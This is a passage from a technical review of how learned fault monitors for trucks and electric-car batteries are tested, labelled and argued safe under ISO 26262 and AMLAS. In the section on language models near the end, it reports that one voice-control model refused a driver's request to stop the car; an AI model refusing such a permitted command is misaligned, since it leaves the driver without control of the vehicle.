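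Outside engines, the loss in accuracy varies widely. *A domain adaptation neural network for digital twin-supported fault diagnosis* (2025) trained a network on 3,600 simulated sequences from a robot and tested it on 90 real ones. Accuracy was 70.0 percent, and rose to 80.2 percent when the network was trained to favour features shared by simulated and real data. In the bearing experiments of *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accuracy on real data was 81.7 percent when 10 percent of the fault examples used in training were real, and 90.7 percent when 70 percent were. With few real examples, the classifier tended to label faulty bearings as normal.

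Detectors trained on simulated faults can perform almost as well as those trained on real ones if the simulator is good enough. *FactoryNet* (2026) includes a test in which a robot arm lifts a box twice as heavy as expected. Detectors using motor current reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 when trained in simulation and 0.99 to 1.00 when trained on real data. But the researchers had calibrated the simulator with real recordings of that same fault. This is a reasonable way to get more use from a few real faults, though it can't help with a fault that nobody has recorded. A review, *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), describes work in which simulated data helped most when real data were scarcest.

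Engineers can check a simulator by reproducing real faults in it and comparing the monitor's results. Suppose the monitor detects 99 percent of many thousands of simulated faults. The engineers then reproduce 20 independent real faults, and the monitor's result in simulation matches its real result every time. At 95 percent confidence, the results could still differ for up to 14 percent of faults. Adding the 1 percent missed in simulation gives a real miss rate of up to 15 percent. If the monitor had detected all 20 real faults, those results alone would have limited the miss rate to 14 percent at the same confidence, without any simulation.

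The thousands of simulated faults therefore add nothing to this statistical claim unless engineers have independent reasons to trust the simulation, as they might for a broken wire that always produces the same voltage. Simulated faults can also expose a monitor's weaknesses with little effort. If a monitor misses a plausible 15 percent drift in simulation, its developers can test it against that drift on a real engine without waiting months for the drift to occur in a customer's car.

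## What records from vehicles in service can show

Records from vehicles in service contain real faults, which benches and simulators can only imitate, and they are the only source for how often those faults occur. Because nobody injected the faults, the labels have to come from drivers' complaints, workshop invoices or technicians' judgements, any of which can be wrong or missing. The public collections also contain far fewer faults than their size suggests. One of the best known has 690,000 charging records but only 55 faulty cars.

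### Twenty-five trucks

*EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 trucks of the same model from August to February. Loggers recorded 13 engine signals, including pressures, temperatures, fuel rate and rotational speed. The team kept the data from when the engine was running and split it into five-minute segments with one reading per second. To protect the data owner, they replaced the 13 signals with eight mathematical combinations of them. Users can still test fault detection on the data, but they can't trace an alarm back to a sensor.

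Technicians studied the sensor traces alongside maintenance reports and labelled each period as normal or as showing signs of a possible engine fault. These labels can capture a fault before the engine fails, which a repair invoice cannot. But the technicians looked at the same signals that the monitors later received, so they may have labelled a faulty period as normal if the fault left no visible sign in the signals and no workshop reported it.

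The team compared nine anomaly detectors, from simple distance measures to neural networks. It trained each one separately for each truck, on 70 percent of that truck's normal segments, and tested it on the remaining normal segments and all the anomalous ones. The alarm limit was the score that 5 percent of the training segments exceeded. These are the F1 scores of three detectors on some of the trucks:

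| Truck | k-means distance | One-class support vector machine | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

All nine averages were 0.64 or 0.65, so the results depended far more on the truck than on the method. The k-means detector, which only measures how far a segment lies from the average normal one, did as well overall as the neural networks, but the autoencoder did better on the most difficult trucks.

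Some trucks' F1 scores may be low because their anomalies are especially subtle, as Hojjati and colleagues conclude, but F1 also depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. A detector that finds 90 percent of anomalous segments and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal ones has an F1 score of 0.94 if anomalies make up 90 percent of the test segments, 0.63 if they make up 5 percent and 0.26 if they make up 1 percent. Differences in that share alone could therefore produce nearly the whole spread of scores in the table. The paper gives neither the share of anomalous segments nor the number of separate faults, so readers can't convert its scores into detection rates.

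The team tested each detector on the truck that supplied its training data, so the experiment also does not show how well a detector would work on a different truck.

### The price of a false alarm

The truck maker Scania has released two much larger datasets for research competitions. The first, from 2016, concerns the air pressure system, which the brakes and gear changes depend on. According to *Evaluating the Role of Data Enrichment Approaches Towards Rare Event Analysis* (2024), it has 60,000 training records and 16,000 test records. In 1,000 of the training records, a component of that system had failed. The other 59,000 come from trucks with failures elsewhere. A classifier trained on this dataset therefore learns to distinguish air pressure system failures from other failures, and its false alarm rate may not hold for healthy trucks.

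Scania set the cost of a false alarm at $10 and the cost of a miss at $500, according to *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024). *THORS* (2018) explains that the first cost represents an unnecessary check by a mechanic, and the second a faulty truck that may break down on the road.

These prices determine when an alarm is worthwhile. If a truck has probability p of a fault, raising an alarm costs 10 × (1 − p) on average and staying silent costs 500 × p. The alarm is cheaper when

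p > 10 ÷ (10 + 500), or about 2 percent.

The fleet should therefore call in a truck with a 3 percent chance of a fault. If a miss cost only $50, the threshold for calling a truck in would be a 17 percent chance of a fault, and at $5,000 it would be 0.2 percent. A truck with a 1 percent chance of a fault would stay on the road if a miss cost $500 but go to the workshop if a miss cost $5,000.

The threshold also has to be compared with how common the fault is. Failures make up 1.7 percent of the training records, just below the 2 percent threshold. Checking every truck in that set would cost $590,000 and checking none would cost $500,000, so the two policies are nearly equal without sensor data. The threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate for trucks on the road, where the fault may be much rarer than in this expert-selected dataset.

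### When a repair counts as a failure

Scania's second dataset covers an engine part whose identity is secret. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned repair records into labels. A part counts as failed if a workshop replaced it or marked it as repaired, and as healthy otherwise. Scania receives invoices only from its own network, so the team limited the data to trucks with a complete service history there.

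In the training set, 2,272 of the 23,550 trucks (9.6 percent) had the part repaired. Scania altered the repair rates to keep them confidential, so 9.6 percent is not the real failure rate.

Each of the 5,045 test histories stops at a randomly chosen reading, and the task is to predict how soon a repair will follow, using five classes that range from more than 48 time steps away to fewer than six. The repair came within 48 steps for 142 trucks. The penalty for warning about a healthy truck is 7 to 10 units, and the penalty for calling a failing truck healthy is 200 to 500, depending on how close the failure is.

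Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, report a total cost of 37,733 for their selected model, the lowest among the results they compare. It is a set of decision trees that uses only each truck's latest reading. Two policies that need no model put this figure in perspective:

| Policy | Total cost on the test trucks |
|---|---|
| Never warn | 56,100 |
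| Warn of imminent failure in every truck | 49,671 |
| Model by Dimidov and colleagues | 37,733 |

Using the model costs 24 percent less than warning about every truck. One earlier competition entry in the comparison scored 49,671, exactly the cost of warning about every truck.

Even the better model gave a warning for 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy trucks, a false alarm rate of 64 percent per truck. It flagged 128 of the 142 failing trucks and missed the other 14, so only about one warning in 26 was correct. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance into a kind of preventive maintenance, in which trucks come in whether or not they need to. That is still worthwhile at Scania's prices, but the same model would be useless as a warning lamp for drivers.

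The model's false alarm rate was only about 16 percent on the trucks used for training. Overfitting may explain part of the higher rate on the test trucks, but the difference in where the histories end probably contributes too. The most influential input was how long the part had been in use, and longer use made the model more likely to classify it as healthy. A healthy training truck's history runs to the end of the study, while a test truck's stops at a random point. Healthy test trucks therefore have less recorded use and look more like the trucks that failed.

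### Battery faults in electric cars

A missed battery fault can end in thermal runaway, a self-heating reaction that can set the car on fire. The use of fleet data has advanced most for battery faults, because electric cars already send voltage, current and temperature readings to online platforms.

*Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) released charging records from 347 cars by three manufacturers, 55 of them faulty. Cars were labelled faulty after drivers reported problems and engineers confirmed them from signs such as lithium plating, short range, overheating or unusual voltages. The team removed data recorded at or near the failure, so a monitor had to detect the problem days or more in advance.

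An ordinary autoencoder may flag a healthy battery because someone charged it in an unusual way. The team's version uses the current and state of charge to predict the resulting voltage and temperature. A large prediction error, like a large residual, then points to the battery rather than the way it was charged. The monitor scores each car by averaging its largest errors. It reached an AUROC of 88.6 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for an ordinary autoencoder. A method based on variation in the readings reached 55.6 percent, barely better than guessing.

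#### What the cheapest setting misses

Zhang and colleagues based the alarm threshold on cost. They estimated that 0.038 to 0.075 percent of cars develop a battery fault, that a fault costs 1 to 5 million yuan and that an inspection costs 8,000 to 55,000 yuan. At the midpoints of these cost ranges, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 31,500 ÷ 3,000,000, or 1.05 percent. This threshold is lower than Scania's. The average car's probability is only 0.0565 percent, so an inspection is worthwhile only for a car judged about 19 times as likely as average to have a fault.

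At the setting with the lowest average cost, the monitor detects only about half of the faults. That cost is 850 yuan per car per year, half the 1,695 yuan cost of never inspecting any car. Missed faults account for about 848 yuan of it, so the estimate assumes a false alarm rate close to zero. A sample of 292 healthy cars is too small to establish that. Even if none of them triggered a false alarm, the true rate could be 1 percent. At that rate, the cost would rise to about 1,170 yuan, and a fleet of a million cars would get roughly 10,000 false warnings and 280 correct ones.

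The calculation is useful to an insurer or a fleet operator, but it is not a safety criterion, because a missed fire is acceptable under it whenever preventing the fire would take too many inspections. A safety mechanism that caught half of the dangerous failures would fall below 60 percent, the level engineers class as low diagnostic coverage.

#### The studies of 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work reuses the same cars. *BatteryBERT for Realistic Battery Fault Detection Using Point-Masked Signal Modeling* (2025) and *BatteryAgent* (2025) both test new methods on the 347 vehicles and keep each car's records on one side of the split between training and test data, which prevents the most obvious leakage. However, these studies add no new faults. Even detecting all 55 faulty cars would support a detection rate of only about 95 percent, and that figure becomes less trustworthy each time another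 team tunes a method on them.

Masse (2026), in *Public Battery Field Data*, surveyed 37 public data releases from vehicles, power grids, homes and other uses. The passenger-car entries total 236 faulty vehicles. Masse also found that two releases from one fleet contain 49 of the same cars under different numbers, so a team that trained a model on one release and tested it on the other would have those cars in both its training and test data.

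A larger fleet study by Cao and colleagues, published in 2025, contributed 61 of the faulty vehicles. Their paper names four fault types, including thermal runaway and leaking electrolyte, but the released data only label each car as faulty or not. Masse also found that the files mix measured cell voltages with outputs of the team's own model that are not identified as such.

Charging stations supply much larger datasets. *SynForceNet* (2026) cites a project with 10,154 vehicles and 30 public stations as evidence that large-scale fault warning has become feasible. In a data release from 30 stations, apparently from the same project, 5,680 of 31,449 charging sessions carry a fault label. But some of those labels record only that the station disconnected an overheating car, and the data don't link sessions to particular vehicles. Masse's survey listed 6,465 faults when it included these sessions;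 the current version, which excludes them, lists 957.

The most detailed labels are in *Cross-modal topology decodes battery faults from sparse voltage snapshots* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026). Engineers investigated 99 electric vehicles after recalls, customer complaints or warnings from a monitoring platform, and took some of the battery packs apart. They assigned each faulty cell one of four faults: excessive inconsistency with its neighbours, abnormal self-discharge, abnormal loss of capacity or an internal short circuit. The paper's monitor compares each cell's voltage with the pack's median for 500 seconds around the end of charging. On vehicles that were not in its training data, it reached 96 percent accuracy and an average F1 score of 0.84.

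These scores are limited evidence of how well the monitor would work across a fleet. Engineers identified faults partly from voltage patterns, such as a steady decline for a short circuit, so the monitor may have learned to reproduce their rules from the same signal. Only 23 of the 99 vehicles had a short circuit, the fault most likely to lead to a fire. Only 12 had no fault, so the reported false alarm rates, between 0 and 3 percent, come largely from healthy cells in faulty packs. Those rates are also per cell. With 14 cells in a pack and independent errors, a rate of 1 percent per cell would flag 13 percent of healthy packs after every charge.

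### What field labels get wrong

Scania counts every replaced part as a failed part, so a monitor's false alarms can corrupt the data used to evaluate it. If workshops replaced Component X as a precaution in all 3,147 healthy trucks that the model flagged, the next dataset would list every one of those trucks as a failure, and the false alarms would count as correct predictions. Mechanics who replace a good part by mistake, as with the flow sensors in GM's notices, create the same error on a smaller scale.

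Preventive replacement also makes it impossible to find out whether the old part, such as a battery, would soon have failed. The workshop can still test the old battery, but an invoice that lists only "battery replaced" does not record the result.

Other faults never reach the records. A driver may not notice a slightly shorter range, or may sell the car. If a monitor detects such a fault, the detection counts as a false alarm, which affects the measured error rates as described earlier. This is probably a minor problem for severe battery faults. At the rate that Zhang and colleagues estimate, the 292 cars labelled normal would contain 0.17 hidden faults on average. Hidden faults matter more for gradual wear because it is much more common and easier to overlook.

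It is also unclear when a fault began, because invoices record only the day of the repair. If a truck drives for 20 time steps with a failed Component X, a reading taken 15 steps before the repair is labelled "12 to 24 steps before failure", although the part had already failed. The battery data have only one label for each car's whole history. Zhang and colleagues could not determine how early their monitor gives a warning, because it found anomalies throughout the faulty cars' records. The defects may have been present from the start, or the monitor may have responded to something else those cars had in common.

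The vehicles in these datasets are also unrepresentative of those on the road. EngineAD covers one truck model over half a year. Component X leaves out trucks whose owners use independent garages, and these trucks may well be older and less carefully maintained. Li and colleagues cannot disclose where their vehicles operated or what they were used for, so a manufacturer cannot judge how closely those vehicles resemble its own.

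### What no bench can supply

Zhang and colleagues estimated a fault rate from 1.2 million electric cars in large Chinese cities. This may be the most valuable number in the battery studies, because engineers need the rate of each kind of fault to turn bench results into an estimated detection rate for a fleet. Many public datasets cannot provide these rates because their owners deliberately changed the failure rates or selected faulty vehicles.

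Large fleets could also supply enough faults. If the estimated rate is annual, as the cost calculation implies, 1.2 million cars develop between 456 and 900 battery faults a year. Supporting a claim of 99 percent detection takes at least 299 faults. But somebody has to investigate each fault, record its cause and share the result.

Field records also show how faults develop. Li and colleagues found cells whose label changed over successive charges, for instance from inconsistency to an internal short circuit, whereas the sensor faults on the Linköping bench start abruptly and stay the same size. Some records in Masse's survey cover more than eight years of heat, cold, rest and changing use, which would take just as long to reproduce on a bench.

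Real failures also begin in places where experimenters might not think to look. Masse cites figures for large grid batteries in which only 3 of 26 failures with a known cause began in the cells. The others began in the control systems or in equipment such as cabling and cooling. Cars may differ, but if they follow a similar pattern, tests that use only faulty cells would leave out most of the failures a monitor needs to detect.

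### Judging a monitor in service

The results for EngineAD, Component X and the batteries of Zhang and Li all come from records that were already complete when they were analysed. A stricter test would run the monitor in service, record each decision when it is made, and compare those decisions with what happens afterwards. The developers could not adjust the threshold to fit the outcome. California's in-use ratio does not provide such a test, because it does not measure whether a monitor's decisions are correct.

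In *Realistic multi-fault diagnostics of millions-scale Li-ion batteries with rapid unsupervised learning*, Xie, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied a monitor to operating data from more than 128,000 batteries used with swapping stations, where drivers exchange an empty battery for a full one. It was correct for 97.33 percent of batteries and 99.66 percent of cells, but when nearly all cells are healthy, a monitor can miss many faults and still have high accuracy. Laboratory tests on recalled batteries confirmed two kinds of fault, low capacity and tiny short circuits. If the monitor's own warnings prompted those recalls, the tests checked its alarms but could not reveal faults it had missed, because only recalled batteries were tested.

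The hard part of any such trial is counting the faults that the monitor misses. If battery faults occur at the rate Zhang and colleagues estimate and a monitor detects half of them, about one unflagged car in 3,500 has a missed fault. Opening 1,000 unflagged packs at random would most likely reveal no missed faults. The manufacturer would have to follow the whole fleet until the missed faults became apparent, and the first sign of some could be a fire.

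## Safety arguments written for learned monitors

An assurance case combines test results, field records and engineering knowledge into one argument that a system is acceptably safe. For a learned battery monitor, the argument is strongest where a simple conventional check can prevent the harm by itself, as a voltage cut-off can prevent overcharging. No such check exists for short circuits inside a cell, so the argument for those depends on how many labelled examples of the fault engineers have for testing.

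### How an assurance case works

An assurance case (or "safety case", when it concerns safety) consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as something that establishes a fact, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. A claim might be that a monitor detects at least 90 percent of dangerous current-sensor faults, and the evidence might be a test report showing that it detected 29 out of 29 such faults. The case also states the context in which the claim holds, such as one type of battery pack charging between −10 and 45 °C.

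*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, which many engineers use to draw the safety case as a diagram. They split the main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Assumptions and context appear beside the claims they affect, and a special symbol marks any claim that still lacks support.

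Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true as well. The test report on 29 faults doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because the engineers must also claim that the faults were independent, correctly labelled and similar to those that occur on the road. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If all 29 sensors came from one supplier, the safety case should record that as a doubt about the argument, along with the engineers' reasons for accepting or resolving it. Recording the doubt saves reviewers from having to find the problem themselves, though it doesn't improve the evidence.

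### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a learned component. The University of York released the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It is guidance, not a standard. The method has six stages, each with a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with software that detects stop signs.

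**Stage 1, scoping.** The engineers describe the vehicle and its surroundings and work out what the component must do, whatever technology it uses. The stop-sign detector must find a sign in 95 percent of video frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, a detector that barely met the last requirement would report a false sign about every three seconds, so the requirement is safe only if the braking system waits for several frames to agree. For a battery monitor, the engineers would similarly have to state whether a false alarm rate is per sample, per cell or per charge.

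In stage 2, the engineers turn these needs into measurable performance and robustness requirements for the learned model. Paterson and colleagues warn that one number is rarely enough, yet their example combines all three needs in a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and leaves the engineers to show that meeting it satisfies each need. Separate limits for missed faults and false alarms would suit a diagnostic monitor better, because a combined score can improve while one of them gets worse.

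**Stage 3, data.** The training and test data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. If the stop-sign images come from Germany, for example, the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. For accuracy, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of skin images that at least three experts must check, with doubtful ones labelled as cancerous. Labelling doubtful battery data as faulty would be cautious when testing for missed faults, but in training it would teach the monitor to raise more false alarms.

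Completeness is the hardest property to achieve when faults are scarce. The stop-sign example requires images of every viable combination of six features, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, up to 1,728 in all. The team can fill gaps with synthetic images. A battery team that wanted four kinds of fault at three temperatures, three charging speeds and three battery ages would need at least one real fault for each of 108 combinations.

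In stage 4, training, the developers record why they chose a type of model and its settings, and test the candidate models on data they have set aside. Several candidates may meet the requirements with different balances of misses and false alarms, so the log should also explain the final choice.

**Stage 5, verification.** The engineers test the chosen model on data not used in its development. They deliberately include many difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog and poor light. This helps to find weaknesses, but the resulting detection rate does not estimate performance in ordinary driving, and in diagnosis it would need reweighting before it could serve as a coverage figure. Mathematical proofs can sometimes show that small disturbances will not change the output, but they take too much computation for many industrial networks.

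In **stage 6, deployment**, the engineers repeat the tests on the vehicle's computer, where a compressed version of the network may perform worse. They also plan how to monitor the component in service and how to notice when the original requirements no longer fit. When a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer was in use, hazards emerged that were missing from the first analysis, and the team had to re-examine it.

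AMLAS sets out what engineers have to justify but not how much evidence is enough. The open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective. A team with 23 faults could complete all six stages and document them thoroughly, yet only have evidence for a detection rate of 88 percent.

### The battery-charge case study

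Skoglund and colleagues at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden examined how an independent assessor could evaluate a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge. The network does not diagnose faults, but the study is relevant because the network's output affects safety and the researchers had to divide the work between conventional and learned parts.

The hazard is overcharging. If the battery is 90 percent full but the network estimates 70 percent, a charger that relies on the estimate will try to add 30 percentage points. The battery could then overheat and go into thermal runaway. Underestimates are therefore the dangerous errors. The researchers name gas escaping into the passenger compartment as the most severe result.

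The main safety requirement is that a wrong estimate must not lead to thermal runaway. The researchers assign much of this requirement to a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block unsafe estimates. The cage falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. The researchers then go through the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262 and decide which part should handle each. This leaves three tasks on the network's side: detecting stuck or oscillating signals during operation, checking the network against known test patterns, and responding properly to out-of-range inputs. They set no limit on how wrong an estimate may be, so their experiments measure sensitivity but don't produce a pass or fail result.

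The researchers used an existing network in their experiments, trained on six discharge cycles of one type of cell. It reads 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature, measured at room temperature, and outputs one estimate. The data include no charging, although the hazard arises during charging. The researchers believe the results are illustrative of charging too.

They simulated faults by forcing one bit of an input number to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. With 62 bits in each of three inputs and two possible values per bit, there were 372 faults. Errors in the voltage changed the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. Some faults had an effect only at certain charge levels. The inputs are scaled between 0 and 1, and one bit of the voltage is already 1 while the value is above 0.5, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing. Once the voltage has fallen to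 0.4 on this scale, the same fault turns it into 1.6. In the experiment, this fault had its main effect below 44 percent charge, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it.

A range check would reject the value of 1.6 before it reached the network, so some of the most disruptive faults are also easy to catch. A bit forced to 0 can be harder to detect, because the value may end up close to zero, which is still within range. Temperature faults of this kind distorted the input data more than any other faults but changed the estimates least, so engineers cannot predict the harm from the size of the input error alone.

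The experiments have two other limits. The researchers compared each faulty estimate with the network's own estimate from clean data, not with the true charge. And a number with one stuck bit still varies, whereas ISO 26262 describes a sensor whose output has frozen at a plausible value.

The researchers leave several matters for later work, including other kinds of sensor failure, data quality, monitoring in service and fallback strategies. They also have not yet evaluated the safety cage, which is the largest gap because the main safety requirement is assigned to the cage. The cage also uses the voltage signal, to which the network proved most sensitive, so a faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in both.

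A team working on fault diagnosis could reuse the hazard analysis, the division between the standards and the method of corrupting the inputs, but it could not expect data of the same quality. A laboratory can measure the true charge throughout a cycle and so obtain thousands of correct labels from one healthy cell, whereas one faulty cell provides only one example of a fault.

### A worked argument for a battery-fault monitor

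Suppose a manufacturer develops a learned monitor that predicts each cell's voltage during charging and flags cells that deviate from the prediction. The monitor is meant to find weak cells and internal short circuits. A weak cell has lost capacity, so it fills up before its neighbours and may overcharge. An internal short circuit can heat a cell until it catches fire. The safety goals keep the ASILs from *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics*, C for preventing overcharge and D for preventing fire.

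The pack also has a conventional cut-off that stops charging when any cell reaches 4.25 volts. It has its own voltage measurement, power supply and switch. The core of the assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off stops charging before a weak cell overcharges dangerously | Hardware analysis and injected faults | Whether 4.25 volts is safe for old cells |
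| The learned monitor cannot disable the cut-off or cut power on the road | Circuit review and tests with the monitor's software crashed | An overlooked shared connection |
| The learned monitor gives a false alarm in fewer than one in 10,000 charges | 30,000 healthy charges without a false alarm | Few charges in very cold weather |
| The learned monitor detects 99 percent of internal short circuits in time | 23 faulty cars, all detected | Far too few faults, all from one fleet |

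The safety argument for overcharging does not rely on the learned monitor. It assigns all of ASIL C to the cut-off and rates the monitor QM, a division that ISO 26262 permits. If the monitor misses a weak cell, the cut-off still stops the charging, and the driver loses only some range and an early warning. The shortage of labelled weak cells therefore makes the monitor less useful without reducing the battery's safety.

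The manufacturer might be tempted to claim credit for both checks. The share of dangerous cases that both miss is

c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two checks and c is the share of cases in which a common cause defeats both. If the learned monitor misses 12 percent, the cut-off misses 1 percent and nothing can defeat both, the result is 0.12 percent. If a common cause defeats both in just 0.5 percent of cases, it rises to 0.62 percent. Collecting enough faults to prove that the learned monitor misses only 1 percent would then reduce the total only to 0.51 percent. Removing the common cause would help much more, and engineers can look for it without a single labelled battery fault.

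The argument for internal short circuits is much weaker. A short circuit can develop at a normal voltage, so it will not trigger the cut-off. A conventional temperature limit may also miss it, because, as Li and colleagues point out, the cooling system often masks the slight warming caused by an early fault, and production cars lack the many sensors found in laboratories. The claim therefore rests on the learned monitor and its 23 faults, which support a detection rate of 88 percent, not 99. To make up the shortfall, the manufacturer would need to collect hundreds of faults or rely on a safeguard other than detection, such as barriers that keep a fire from spreading between cells.

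Two recalls of plug-in hybrids show what can happen when safety depends on detecting such faults. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V789* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Ford describes software it had introduced to detect damaged cells and stop charging. By November 5, 2025, battery cells had vented in seven cars with the new software, all in Europe. Ford recovered data from two of them and found no earlier anomaly that would have triggered the software. It also took apart cells from packs that the software had flagged, but had learned nothing more about the root cause.

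Chrysler had a similar experience with its Jeeps. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025), it reports nine fires in vehicles with its detection software, which it judged "ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities". Neither company describes its software as machine-learned, so the recalls aren't evidence that learned monitors are worse than others. But they show that a fault can reach a dangerous stage without triggering software designed to find it. A more sensitive algorithm might have found signs of a fault in Ford's data, or the data might not have contained any.

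While Ford worked on a remedy, it told owners to limit how far they charged their batteries. This restriction does not depend on detecting the fault. NHTSA (2026) lists a further recall of 24,690 Ford and Lincoln plug-in hybrids in February 2026, again because cells may short-circuit, with the remedy still under development.

### Supervision while the vehicle is running

Engineers can also supervise a learned monitor while it runs. The simplest method is to check that each input lies within a possible range and does not change impossibly fast. These checks need few resources and are easy to test, but they miss a sensor that reads slightly low. An out-of-distribution detector flags combinations of inputs unlike those in the training data. But in the Linköping engine experiments, ignoring unfamiliar data also meant missing more faults.

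The system therefore needs a fallback for when the supervisor rejects the input. For a battery, the fallback could be to stop charging, or to charge slowly to a lower limit using only conventional checks. The safety calculation has to include the fallback. If the supervisor switches off the learned monitor in 10 percent of charges, and the monitor detects 88 percent of faults in the rest, the overall detection rate is only 79 percent unless the fallback can detect the same faults.

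#### The FAME experiment

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang of National Taiwan University propose a supervisor called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write a safety requirement as a precise rule about signals and time, and a tool turns the rule into a small program that checks it continuously. A rule for the battery cut-off might be:

whenever a cell exceeds 4.25 volts, the charging current must reach zero within one second.

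Yang and Wang tested FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstacles, the detector failed 31 times without reporting a problem, and FAME caught 29 of these failures (93.5 percent). In 100 ordinary scenarios, FAME gave no false alarms. It used less than 0.1 percent of the computing time the detector needed.

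With only 31 failures, the result supports a detection rate of about 81 percent at 95 percent confidence. Yang and Wang calculate that false alarms could occur on up to 3.6 percent of drives, which would be far too many if each alarm triggered an emergency stop. The test is also partly circular, since they identified the detector's failures with the same rule that FAME enforces. A high score shows that the program applies the rule correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the rule covers the dangerous situations.

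In the two missed failures, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule, which covered only objects classified as pedestrians, did not apply. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids the detector to label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of where the pedestrians are, but a car can check it only if it has another way of recognising them.

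#### Does a simple monitor make a learned component certifiable?

Yang and Wang suggest dividing an ASIL D requirement between a complex AI component and a simpler monitor, which engineers might verify only to ASIL B. But ISO 26262 permits dividing ASIL D only into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If the monitor reaches only ASIL B, the AI component must also reach ASIL B, which its developers hoped to avoid. If the AI component is QM, the monitor must meet ASIL D.

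A monitor developed to ASIL D could still enforce an inadequate rule. Skoglund and colleagues state that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component; otherwise, that component keeps part of the safety requirement. This is achievable for overcharging because the danger depends largely on a quantity that the car can measure. For an internal short circuit, engineers could require the learned monitor to report every short-circuited cell, but the car could not check whether it had done so without already knowing which cells have short circuits.

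Even a well-chosen cut-off rule can fail if it shares an input with the learned monitor. Suppose both use a voltage sensor that reads 0.1 volts low. A cell at 4.30 volts then reads 4.20, so the network classifies the cell as healthy and the cut-off allows charging to continue. Tests that disable one check at a time will not reveal this problem. Engineers also need to inject the same error into both checks and, if both fail, give the cut-off a separate sensor.

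A simple monitor can make a learned component acceptable if the monitor can prevent the harm alone, using its own measurements. The safety argument is then mostly about the monitor, and the developers do not have to prove that the learned component is safe.

### Language models as diagnostic aids

Language models can suggest likely faults to a technician, but they are poorly suited to functions that have a safety requirement. *BatteryAgent* uses one to rate six kinds of battery problem from 0 to 5. Over 50 charging segments from one faulty car, it consistently rated an internal short circuit as the most serious, at 3.68 on average. But the car's only label was "abnormal", so the ratings could be consistently wrong. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) studies voice control of vehicles, but some of its concerns also apply to diagnosis. A carmaker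 that buys a general-purpose model has little control over its training data, and Lee and colleagues add that the supplier may update the model after the carmaker has completed its assurance case. In a test with 30 spoken commands, three of the four models took about 2 to 4 seconds on average from speech to action, while the other took up to 105 seconds. One model refused a request to stop the car. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. A delay of several seconds hardly matters in a workshop, where the technician can also test the suspected part before replacing it.

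## Where regulators, manufacturers and engineers disagree

Two disputes over learned monitors are specific to machine learning: whether a learned component can have an ASIL, and whether it may keep learning after approval. The others, about documentation, false alarms and the cost of testing, mostly predate learned monitors. In November 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sent CARB a 17-page letter on its proposed changes to the OBD rules. The letter details the manufacturers' position but never mentions machine learning. Its arguments, like CARB's, concern OBD in general and apply to learned monitors only by inference.

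### Can a learned component have an ASIL?

Volkswagen's software company, CARIAD, sees a gap between the two main standards. According to its 2025 paper *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software*, ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system should achieve an ASIL, while ISO 26262 describes the ASILs but has no test methods or life-cycle phases for machine learning. A carmaker that orders a machine-learning battery monitor "to ASIL B" therefore has no agreed list of work to require from its supplier.

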